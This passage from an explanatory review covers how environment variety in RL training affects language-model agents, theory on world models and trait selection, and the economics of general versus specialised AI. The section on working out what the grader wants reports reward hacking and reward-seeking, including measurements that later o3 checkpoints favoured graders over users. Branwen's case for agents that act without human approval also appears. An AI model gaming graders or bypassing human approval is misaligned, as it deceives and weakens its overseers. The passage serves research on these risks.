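| 3 kinds of puzzle | 53.0 |
| 5 kinds | 52.9 |
| 7 kinds | 53.1 |
| 10 kinds | 53.6 |
| Mathematics problems only | 53.9 |

Most of the improvement came with the first kind of puzzle. Going from three kinds to ten added only 0.6 points, and training on mathematics alone did slightly better than training on all ten. The results support the claim that practice on puzzles can help with other kinds of problem, but they provide little evidence about the value of variety. The puzzles also require a single answer rather than a series of actions in an environment.

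### When more environments make an agent worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments that present tasks as images, including mazes, sliding-block puzzles, card games and questions about diagrams. They held back 30 for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-weight model that can read images, on increasing numbers of the rest.

When the total amount of training was fixed, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell as the number of environments grew, possibly because each environment received a smaller share of the training. The team therefore repeated the experiment with 256 examples from every environment, so that total training grew with the number of environments.

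Success on unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Success on familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 and fell to 42.1% with 160. Both declines occurred even though the model trained on 160 environments had more practice in total. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so the declines may depend partly on which environments the team added late.

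Gradient conflict between environments is one possible cause. Zhu and colleagues made two versions of each of six environments, one with images and one with the same information as text. For each version, they trained one model on each environment and another on all six.

| Version | Average of the separate models | Model trained on all six | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% | 1.3% |
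| Images | 48.4% | 43.2% | 10.7% |

The difference is clearest on a small sudoku puzzle. With images, a model trained only on sudoku solved 72.9% of puzzles, and the model trained on all six environments solved 59.1%. With text, the scores were 82.1% and 80.2%.

The team then measured gradient conflict by cosine similarity, which is negative when two environments push the weights in opposing directions. The image versions produced more extreme values, including several strongly negative ones. Both versions used the same task logic, so the rules of the games alone cannot explain the conflict.

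Some of the loss may simply come from less training in each environment. Every model had the same total amount of training, so the one trained on all six environments had about a sixth of that in each. Image tasks are harder to learn, so less training may have hurt performance on them more.

Training in one environment can also improve performance in another. Training only on rotating a grid of numbers raised the image model's score on reading a grid in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on the spiral task itself did.

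### Choosing environments by ability

If environments can help or hinder one another, choosing them well may matter more than having many. Zhu and colleagues chose theirs by the abilities each one exercises. They collected 40 attempts at each environment, half by their small model and half by a stronger one. GPT-5 then divided every attempt into short steps, such as identifying the target's position, and merged steps that meant the same thing. This produced a list of 72 core abilities.

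The selection method starts with no environments and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

gain = new abilities − redundancy − conflict

A candidate environment's redundancy is its similarity to the most similar environment already chosen. Its conflict is its strongest interference with any of them, measured from the directions of the weight changes. The method subtracts both from the value of the abilities the candidate would add. Suppose one candidate would add abilities worth 3 points but has redundancy 0.9 and conflict 0.4. Its gain is 3 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.7. Another would add only 2 points but has redundancy 0.1 and no conflict, so its gain is 1.9 and the method chooses it first.

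Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities. The next table gives results on the unseen environments after the same total amount of practice.

| Training set | One-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 available environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 picked at random from human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 picked for differences in their code | 18.6 | 9.9 |
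| 30 picked by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 picked by ability, ignoring conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 |

Training on the random set, the full set or the set chosen without considering conflict made the model worse at multi-step tasks than it was before training. Environments that look different to people, or have different code, may still exercise much the same abilities.

Three caveats apply. When all 170 environments received 256 examples each, the full set scored 20.5 on one-step tasks, almost as much as the chosen 30, though it still trailed on multi-step tasks with 9.8. The list of abilities also came from all 200 environments, apparently including the 30 that the team held back, so information about the test may have influenced the method. Finally, the scores in this table are far below the peak of 36.4% in the earlier experiment, even though the unseen environments were supposed to be the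 same. The difference has no obvious explanation, so it is safer to compare results within each experiment than between them.

### Detail, long plans and realism

Developers also need to know what makes a single environment useful. Liu and colleagues trained their small Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. Besides WebShop and SciWorld, they used ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid.

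They measured how much information each environment presents by the average number of characters in its descriptions, and planning by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. The table's last column is the model's combined success rate in the three unseen environments after training, divided by its combined rate before training.

| Trained in | Characters per description | Average steps | Share of unseen performance kept |
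|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 91% |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 86% |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 74% |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 71% |

Performance fell in all 12 combinations of training environment and unseen environment, so "better transfer" here means that the model lost less of its existing ability. It lost the least after training in the two environments that combined long descriptions with many steps. Smaller gains during training do not fully explain this. After the team doubled the training in Sokoban, the model had improved more there than it had in ALFWorld, yet it still kept about 82% of its performance elsewhere.

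Realism seemed to matter little. The model succeeded in 13% of SciWorld tasks after training in Sokoban and 10% after training in ALFWorld, even though SciWorld resembles ALFWorld and not Sokoban. Both SciWorld and ALFWorld involve moving objects between rooms and using them.

With only four environments, many other properties could fit the same ranking. The planning measure is also ambiguous. The starting model failed most tasks in every environment, and each failure counted as 50 steps, so the average mainly reflects how often it failed. The cause may therefore be difficulty rather than planning. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

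A direct test of one of the two properties added irrelevant details to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. The model might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor in the kitchen showed a shopping page. The tasks, actions and scoring stayed the same.

The details improved combined performance in the unseen environments in all six comparisons, by between 6% and 33%. The largest gain came after training in WebShop, when the details raised success in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% the model had achieved before training. In the other 14 individual tests, the model still did worse than before training, though usually by less than without the details.

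This experiment is stronger causal evidence than the ranking, but information itself may not be the cause. The added text was deliberately useless, so the model may have benefited from learning to ignore distractions. Similarly, random noise in the targets of Kouvaris's simulated gene network delayed overfitting. Liu and colleagues did not run a similar test for planning.

### Demonstrations, reasoning and scaffolding

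How developers prepare the model can matter as much as the environment. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without an earlier stage in which the model imitated demonstrations from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 11% in the model that had imitated the demonstrations and by 56% in the one that had not. The demonstrations did not include Sokoban, and after reinforcement learning in WebShop, success in Sokoban fell by 36% in the model that had imitated them and rose slightly in the other. Imitation seems to have protected the skills it covered but made others easier to lose in later training.

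Imitation alone can produce a much less general model than reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues trained their model to copy a stronger model's puzzle solutions, its average on the other tests fell from 50.4 to 38.4. Reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle raised it to 53.6. They suggest that the model learned how to construct a solution by trying and failing, rather than learning particular solutions as it did by copying.

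Written reasoning also affected how well training carried over to other environments. In one of the Meta team's experiments, a model trained in ALFWorld while reasoning step by step succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks. A model trained to give its actions directly succeeded in only 1%, although it had also learned ALFWorld well. The team tested this second model without reasoning too, so part of the gap may reflect how much the model needs reasoning in WebShop. In a few other combinations of training and test environments, the model without reasoning did better.

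Scaffolding is the software and extra information that surround a model as it works. Zhu and colleagues reduced it during training as their model improved. The model started with a text version of each image, a summary of the important facts, hints and the rules of the game. The team removed these aids one by one until only the image and a basic description of the task remained. The puzzles also grew larger within each stage.

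Gradually removing aids, combined with the 30 chosen environments, raised the score on unseen multi-step tasks from 12.2 to 16.8, but the score on one-step tasks only from 21.0 to 22.1. This probably helped because the early aids let the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

The same aids had a larger effect on a model with no extra training. Given a text summary of the important facts in each image, this model scored 32.9 on unseen one-step tasks and 21.4 on multi-step ones, both higher than the fully trained model's scores without the summary. Much of the apparent failure to generalise was therefore difficulty in reading images, which better scaffolding could reduce without making the model itself more general.

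### Why the results differ

The experiments varied different things and used very different tests.

| Model | Training environments | Held-out test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Dong and colleagues) | None or 1,978, with databases and tools | Four outside tests of tool use | Rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with shrinking gains |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights (Wang and colleagues) | 10 or 80, same amount of imitation | Desktop software | Modest gain, smaller than from doubling the data |
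| Qwen2.5-7B (Li and colleagues) | 3 or 10 kinds of puzzle | Logic, mathematics, science and instructions | Rose from 53.0 to 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (Zhu and colleagues) | 60 or 160, with images | 30 unseen environments | Fell from 36.4% to 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (Zhu and colleagues) | All 170 or a chosen 30, same practice | 30 unseen environments, one-step tasks | 17.6 with all, 21.0 with the chosen 30 |
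| Llama 3.1 8B (Liu and colleagues) | One of four | The other three | Kept 71% to 91% of its earlier performance |

Shared structure explains much of the contrast between the first row and the fourth. Every environment in *Agent-World* requires the model to read tool descriptions, call the tools in a sensible order and track changes to the database. The outside tests require the same skills, so each new environment gives the model more practice at them. The image environments have less in common. Reading a hand of cards does little to prepare a model for navigating a maze, and a small model may have to use the same weights for both.

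The model's skill before training also matters. A model that has barely begun to use tools can gain a lot from almost any suitable practice. Llama had already learned something about all four of its environments, so training in one could weaken its skills in the others. This may be why one experiment found a doubling and another found only losses of different sizes.

These results fit the earlier experiments on small networks, in which adding tasks favoured a general method when the tasks belonged to one family. The number of environments is therefore a poor guide by itself, and developers should expect the most from environments that require the same underlying skills in different settings. They should also test old skills along with new ones.

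### Do the findings apply to larger models?

Most of these models had 4 billion to 14 billion weights, and some trained only briefly. The Meta experiments lasted 150 rounds, and most of those with images used 7,680 examples. Longer training might overcome some of the interference or erode more of the models' earlier skills.

Some findings carried over between small models. The 30 environments chosen using a 4-billion-parameter model also worked best for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 23.2 on unseen one-step tasks after training on them, compared with 19.6 after training on all the environments. The same 30 also beat a random selection for a model from a different family.

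The exact number of environments beyond which adding more becomes harmful is less likely to hold for larger models. In the robot-control experiments by Nauman and colleagues, tasks conflicted less often as networks grew, so a much larger model might keep improving well beyond 60 image environments. It would also interpret images better, which would remove one source of difficulty.

Only Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a very large model, with 397 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. On OSWorld, which includes software the model had practised on, it improved by 10.4 points, compared with 7.6 for the 35-billion-weight version. On WebArena, whose sites it had not seen, it improved less than the smaller model did, by 2.0 points compared with 3.7, though it also started from a higher score. These differences could easily be chance, because there were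 only two models, each trained once. The team also did not vary the number of environments for the larger model.

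## What does varied training favour inside a learner?

The language-model experiments measured how varied training changed an agent's scores on other tasks. Mathematical work can identify some of what an agent must have learned to succeed at many goals. It also helps explain which strategies become more common as training becomes more varied.

### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, which is an internal basis for predicting what an action will lead to. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, because it can keep observing the world and reacting to it.

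The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees the full current state. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the odds that an action in a given state leads to a given result never change. A goal consists of up to n steps in a fixed order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

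An agent needs some idea of how likely each option is to work in order to choose well, so we can infer what it knows from its choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We ask an agent to choose between two goals for its next 50 pulls, either opening the door more than k times or opening it k times or fewer. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and switches when k reaches 35. We can estimate the 70% from that switching point, without looking inside the agent. Repeating this for every state and action gives a full set of predictions about the environment.

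The error in each estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with even odds, the estimate from a perfect agent with 51-step goals is within 0.1 of the true probability. An agent a tenth as successful as the best possible one gives the same accuracy if its goals have 501 steps. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, the error for the perfect agent with 51-step goals can be 0.02, twice the event's actual probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event.

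For this result to hold, the goals must take several steps as well as being varied. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its first action. Its choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are, so its behaviour contains no information about its environment.

The team also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents that trained on longer records of experience could pursue longer goals, and the average error in the recovered world model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the proof's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to settings where the agent can't see everything and chance plays a larger part. It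 also proves that a world model can be recovered from less general agents, since goals that combine only two different sub-goals are sufficient.

The theorem does not show that an agent uses its knowledge to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also meet the conditions, and we could recover the probabilities from it in the same way. So we cannot use the theorem to determine whether an agent has one general skill or many narrow ones. The theorem also concerns many goals in one environment. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changed environments requires more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect.

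The proof requires competence at only a small set of well-chosen goals, so practice on a few simple tasks could in principle give an agent the knowledge it needs for any other task in the same environment. This somewhat supports the easy-path hypothesis, but an agent that could not use this knowledge to plan would still benefit little from it.

Richens and colleagues also suggest that the theorem could explain how reasoning and imagination evolved without special pressures such as uncertain food or complex social life. An animal that gets only one try at each of many simple goals would need a world model, which could then support reasoning and imagination. But the theorem does not show which animals face so many goals, or why only some of those animals evolved the ability to meet them. Diet, habitat and social life could still explain that.

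### Which distinctions a model keeps

An agent doesn't need to represent every detail of the world. The differences a language model must represent to predict text as well as possible depend on its "task ecology", the mix of contexts in which it has to predict the next word (Dalla Riva, 2026, *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*).

Suppose a model learns about dolphins and sharks, which come up equally often. If every sentence is about where they live, the next word is "sea" for both, and a model that treats them as the same animal predicts it just as well as one that tells them apart. Sentences about how they breathe require different answers, "lungs" and "gills". A model that has merged the two animals can only guess which answer is right, so its loss on each of these predictions is one bit, the information in a coin toss. If a tenth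 of the sentences are about breathing, the average loss from merging the animals is 0.1 bits per prediction.

Dalla Riva's theorem generalises this. A model's lowest possible error is the unavoidable uncertainty in the text plus an excess caused by merging things that the tasks distinguish. The excess is zero only if the model merges nothing that the training contexts separate. The simplest model with no excess error keeps exactly the distinctions its tasks require.

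One of the paper's calculations used translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, and treated each language as a state of the world. As the set of contexts grew, the number of groups of languages a perfect predictor had to distinguish rose from one to two, then three, then five.

Training on a broad mix of tasks therefore helps a model keep distinctions that it could lose with narrow training, but only if the added tasks require new distinctions. A thousand more sentences about where sharks live would not help the model tell sharks from dolphins. This may be one reason Zhu and colleagues got better results with 30 environments chosen by ability than with all 170.

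Rare tasks only weakly protect the distinctions they depend on. If sentences about breathing make up only 0.1% of the text, merging the animals raises the average loss by 0.001 bits per prediction, and even a slight preference for simpler models could outweigh that. Animals can lose rarely used abilities for a similar reason.

The theorem also implies that a model can be perfect on its training tasks and still fail on a new task that requires it to distinguish cases it has learned to treat as the same. Baxter's small network had this problem after training on a single task. Dalla Riva's experiments with small language models suggest that later training on suitable tasks can restore missing distinctions.

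These results assume a finite set of states, a fixed mix of tasks, and weights that do not change between tasks. They describe the best possible predictor, and Dalla Riva says they do not prove that ordinary training will find it. A real model may miss useful distinctions because it is too small or has not trained long enough. It may also keep distinctions it does not need for its current tasks, which could help it on a new one.

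### How a strategy spreads through training

Both theorems concern a model that already performs well. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how selection changes a population along the way:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

In biology, s is an individual's amount of a trait, such as its height, and ω is its number of offspring relative to the average. ΔT is the change in the population's average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' relative number of offspring. It includes the effect of, for example, mutations that tend to make offspring shorter than their parents.

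*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for reinforcement learning. Here the population is all the answers a model might give, and ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If a trait is visible in the answer itself, the last term is zero and only the covariance remains, because the same answer has the same trait before and after the update.

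Suppose a model checks its work in half of its answers. An update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance between checking and these multipliers is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5, or 0.1, so the model now checks its work in 60% of answers. If the model never checked its work, the covariance would be zero and training could not make checking more common, however useful it would be.

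A trait can also spread without causing higher scores, if it tends to occur in answers that score well for another reason. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They first trained a simple system that chose among 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but traits that were more common in good answers still spread during training, and traits that were more common in bad answers became rarer, as the equation predicts.

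They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the version. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model, the team gave it the same question with two different wrong suggestions. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the changes in this measure over 100 updates.

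This is good evidence that researchers can use the equation to track a trait in a small language model. But the experiment used only one kind of task, so any claim about the effect of variety needs further argument.

### Why variety favours widely useful strategies

Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, spread evenly over its training environments. All 1,000 reinforce a strategy that works in every environment, while a trick that works in only one is reinforced only by the updates from that environment.

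| Environments | Updates that reinforce one environment's trick | Updates that reinforce the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

The trick may still win if it is more effective where it works. Suppose each update there strengthens the trick five times as much as the general strategy. With two environments, the trick gets the equivalent of 2,500 updates, compared with 1,000 for the general strategy. With ten environments, it gets only 500. The general strategy has the advantage once there are more than five environments. Whitlock's argument that specialists adapt faster relies on a similar dilution.

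This calculation assumes that reinforcement carries over between environments. If a model learns separately in each environment to check its work, checking gets no more reinforcement than any local trick. The calculation also assumes that total training is fixed. If developers add updates along with environments, each trick keeps the reinforcement it had before. A model with a conditional policy could also keep a separate trick for every environment, each only weakly trained.

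*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, formalises this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which gives a quantitative account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The team tested it on different RL pipelines and models. The paper comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

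The prediction is about which strategies become more common, so it does not imply that more varied training will raise scores. When Zhu and colleagues added environments while keeping the total amount of training fixed, their model sometimes got worse. Less training in each environment weakens all the local tricks, and performance can fall if the model has no general strategy good enough to replace them.

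### Working out what the grader wants

Working out what the grader rewards could be a useful strategy in almost any training environment. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through actions its designers did not intend. A well-known game-playing program steered a boat in circles to collect points. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat on a test only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers wanted.

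*Physics of RL*, an online essay, presents a toy mathematical model of when this strategy should spread. In the model, the learner approaches each attempt at a task either by reasoning about the reward or by using a skill specific to that environment. Either approach can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the learner uses it. Improvement in one environment carries over to others, especially similar ones.

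In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher success rate than the local skill and the local skill is slow to catch up. It can also win from an equal start by improving faster. If reward-seeking carries over between environments better than local skills do, adding environments helps it, and with enough of them it can dominate even if it is rare at first. In the model, each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the number of environments required by roughly the same factor.

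The essay's simulations gave the same result when environments differed in difficulty and similarity, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred between environments at least as well as local skills. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The essay acknowledges that others are unrealistic, such as the assumption that practice at a task does not help a learner that reasons about reward. A reader added that reasoning about reward might have drawbacks, which would make local skills the better choice in some cases.

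Another reader points out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The model's logic should apply to any widely useful skill, so varied training could favour careful reasoning as much as reward-seeking. Which spreads most would depend on how common each is at first, how much it helps and how well it carries over.

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported measurements of reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. They trained each version on invented documents that described conflicting preferences about code. In some documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred ordinary loops. A fictional European regulation served as a control. The researchers made the model choose between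 the grader and another authority because documents that described only the grader's preference might have made the model use list comprehensions more often simply by mentioning them.

Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often. This is evidence that reward-seeking can become more common during RL. However, the versions differed in how much training they had received, so the comparison does not show whether variety caused the change.

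In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written during a training course for AI safety researchers, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3 but did not find it. RLVR is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Olmo 3 suited the test because its developers had published versions from before and after this training.

The two results can both be right, because o3 and Olmo 3 are different models with different training. The toy model could also fit both, since it predicts that reward-seeking will dominate only when training is varied enough, so the two results are a weak test of the claim about variety. *Physics of RL* proposes a better test, which is to give a model some initial tendency to seek reward, train it on different numbers of environments, and check whether a weaker initial tendency is enough to take over when there are more environments.

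## Does economic theory predict general AI systems or specialised ones?

Training can produce a very general model, but customers may still choose a cheaper product that does one job well. Economists have long asked similar questions about workers: why most do one job rather than many, and what stops them from specialising further.

### Why people specialise

Adam Smith argued in *Of The Division of Labor* (1776) that most of the skill and dexterity people bring to their work comes from the division of labour. Learning a task takes time, and someone who does only that task gets more use out of what they learn.

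Suppose a worker's output on a task equals the time spent learning it multiplied by the time spent doing it. A worker who divides a year equally between two tasks spends a quarter of the year learning each one and a quarter doing it, which produces 1/16 of a unit of each. Two such workers together produce 1/8 of a unit of each. If each worker instead takes a different task, and spends half the year learning it and half doing it, together they produce 1/4 of a unit of each, twice as much. Neither worker needs any special talent for this gain to occur.

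Specialists also need enough customers. In the chapter *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Adam Smith gives the example of a porter, who can make a living only in a large town.

Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, applied this idea to firms. A firm carries out many tasks, such as storing materials, making parts and selling the product, and some cost less per unit at higher volume. In a young industry, no single task provides enough work to support a specialist firm, so each firm does everything itself. As the industry grows, a specialist can take over one task for many firms and do it more cheaply.

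Cotton mills, for example, at first built their own machines. Separate firms later took over this work and gradually dropped sidelines such as making locomotives. When the cotton textile market declined in the 1920s, the machinery firms diversified again, into products as different as paper machinery and refrigerators.

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market does. A large city may have enough sick children to support a separate doctor for each childhood disease. But parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several doctors to find out. Most paediatricians therefore treat a wide range of illnesses.

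In their model, each member of a team of n specialists produces a net output of

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is output before coordination costs, H is general knowledge and C is each member's share of the coordination costs. Suppose B is 10√n and C is n. Someone working alone produces 9, while the best team has 25 members, who produce 25 each. If coordination costs double, the best team shrinks to six. If greater knowledge doubles B instead, it grows to 100.

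In Becker and Murphy's model, greater general knowledge leads to more specialisation, even though people who know more could do more jobs. This is because they assume that general knowledge makes specialised training more productive. The history of medicine fits this pattern. They estimate that at most 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors in recent years.

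### What changes when a skill can be copied

Some of the reasons humans specialise don't apply to software. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning, whereas developers can copy a trained program's skills as easily as downloading a file. They can also use the combined experience of thousands of self-driving cars to improve the software in all of them. A company can therefore train one system in both law and accounting, run it in many places at once, and spread the cost of training over all its users.

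Copying makes specialised software cheaper for each user too, so it does not by itself favour general systems. It removes the limit that a human lifetime places on learning, but other reasons to specialise remain. A small specialised model may need much less computing power per answer. Tasks that share a network's weights can also interfere with one another, as they did in some of the experiments on training environments.

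Smith's point that market size limits specialisation also applies to AI systems. A developer has to pay for a specialised system's data, training and testing before anyone uses it, so the system needs enough users to cover these costs. A general system can perform thousands of rare tasks that would each have too few users to cover the costs of a specialised system.

Coordination costs may be lower for AI systems than for human workers, but they won't disappear. Becker and Murphy's coordination costs include those from workers shirking or holding out for a larger share of the team's output, and programs owned by one company need not do either. But someone or something still has to choose the right system and give it the information it needs. A person with a vague problem may not know whether to consult a tax program or a legal one, much as parents may not know which specialist their child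 needs.

Training on several tasks together may also cost less than training on each separately, as in Baxter's example of recognising different handwritten letters. Economists call such savings economies of scope. *The Division of Labour and Increasing Returns to Scale* shows that whether a larger market leads to more specialisation depends on how scale affects these economies. If these savings remain large as AI systems grow, a larger market could support bigger general systems instead of more specialised ones.

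### When does a specialised system pay for itself?

Suppose a developer is considering a system that only reads insurance claims. It is worth building if

a × N > F

where a is its advantage per use over a general system, N is the number of uses and F is the cost of building it. Suppose it reads 10 percentage points more claims correctly than the general system, and each point is worth 1 cent per claim. Its advantage is then 10 cents per claim, so if it costs $1 million to build, it has to read 10 million claims to break even.

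The general system may improve in the meantime. If it gains 20 points a year, the specialised system has only half a year to repay its cost. Its lead averages 5 points over that period, so it has to read 20 million claims in six months, a rate of 40 million a year.

More generally, if the lead starts at L points and the general system gains g points a year, the total advantage is

v × n × L²/(2g)

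where v is the value of one point per use and n is the number of uses a year. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | How long the advantage lasts | Claims a year needed to repay $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lead stays at 10 points for five years, then ends | 5 years | 2 million |
| General system gains 2 points a year | 5 years | 4 million |
| General system gains 20 points a year | 6 months | 40 million |
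| Gains 20 points a year, but the specialised system costs 5 cents less per claim to run | 9 months | About 18 million |
| Gains 20 points a year, and the specialised system launches three months late | 3 months | 160 million |

When general systems improve slowly, a specialised system has much longer to repay its cost. Even when they improve quickly, a specialised system can be worthwhile if it handles enough work. An insurer with 100 million claims a year would gain $2.5 million from the six-month lead, well above the $1 million cost. Delays to the specialised system are especially damaging because they reduce both the size of its lead and the time the lead lasts.

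A specialised system's lower running cost can matter even after its accuracy lead has gone. If the general system stopped improving once it matched the specialised one, the specialised system would still save 5 cents per claim for as long as the general system cost more to run. However, general systems may become cheaper to run as well as more accurate.

The developer of a specialised system may not receive its full benefit. Stigler notes that a new specialist firm can't charge customers more than it would cost them to do the work themselves. A general system similarly limits what the developer can charge, because customers can switch to it if the specialised system's price exceeds its advantage over the general one.

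These calculations also assume that the specialised system stays the same while the general one improves. In practice, the developer of the specialised system might build it by adapting a general model, and do so again whenever a better one comes out. If each adaptation cost $100,000 and restored the 10-point lead, 4 million claims a year would be enough even with fast general progress. Better general models would then make specialised training more productive, which resembles Becker and Murphy's point about knowledge.

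Economic theory therefore predicts different outcomes for different tasks. Fast progress in general AI favours general systems for rare tasks, while specialised systems have the best prospects where task volume is high, running costs matter, or a developer can adapt a general model cheaply.

### Bounded services or independent agents?

Drexler applied similar reasoning to very advanced AI. He proposed that many systems, each with a bounded task, could together do everything people might want from a general agent. One system might drive cars and another design spacecraft, while others would develop new services as people asked for them. He called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services".

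Drexler argues that customers pay for particular services, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a safe journey, and that no single service requires every possible skill. He therefore sees little economic reason to combine all skills in one agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Separate components are also easier to test and reuse, and developers can use one system to check another's work.

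One objection is that building so many systems would cost too much. Drexler expects AI to automate more and more of its own development, which would lower the cost of each service. But the same automation could make general systems improve faster. In the insurance example, if automation halved the cost of building the specialised system and doubled the general system's progress from 20 points a year to 40, the specialised system would still have to read claims at a rate of 40 million a year to break even.

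Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that systems that choose their own actions will outcompete those that only advise people. Customers usually want the result rather than the advice, such as a ride somewhere rather than directions. Waiting for human approval also slows a system down. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed.

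Branwen also argues that acting makes systems better at learning. A system that can choose which data to collect or which experiment to run next can learn more efficiently than one that takes whatever data it receives. A system that can act can always choose only to give advice, so in principle it should do at least as well as an adviser, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

Drexler accepts that speed will favour direct AI control in tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks people will keep control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is usually more time. His best reply to Branwen is that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so people would lose little by making the final choice. They could also approve in advance a strategy that allows rapid responses, as governments do with nuclear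 deterrence.

Branwen's best answer is that human choice may stop adding anything useful. When people and chess programs first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, the humans mainly picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. People who rely on a system may also lose the skill they need to check it.

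The chess example is strong evidence about tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, but weaker evidence about strategic decisions, where people may disagree about what counts as success. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, though he expects the competitive pressure to remain.

This debate is about independence as well as general competence, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a trading program can act without approval but have no other skill, and a chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject without taking any action. Drexler argues mainly against a single self-directed agent, so his view allows for models with broad knowledge, and his services can include agents with bounded tasks. Branwen predicts more independence, which need not mean more breadth.

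However, independence may indirectly favour breadth. A system responsible for a whole job needs either all the skills the job requires or the ability to call on other systems that have them. Each handover to another system can cause delays and lose information, much as human approval can. If these delays and losses are large, a system that can do the whole job itself has an advantage.

### Cooks in a shared kitchen

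In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) tested when teams divide their work. They trained pairs of agents to make soup in a simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked. In a specialist team, one agent might put ingredients in the pot while the other fetched bowls and served. In a generalist team, each agent made whole soups on its own.

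The team predicted that agents would specialise when they couldn't do the same work in parallel. They estimated how much a second independent cook would speed up the work:

S = 1/Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)

where fᵢ is the share of time that step i takes and sᵢ is how much a second cook speeds up that step. Suppose cooking in the pot takes half the time. With only one pot, a second cook can double the speed of the other steps but not of the cooking, so S is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. With two pots and no other bottleneck, S is 2.

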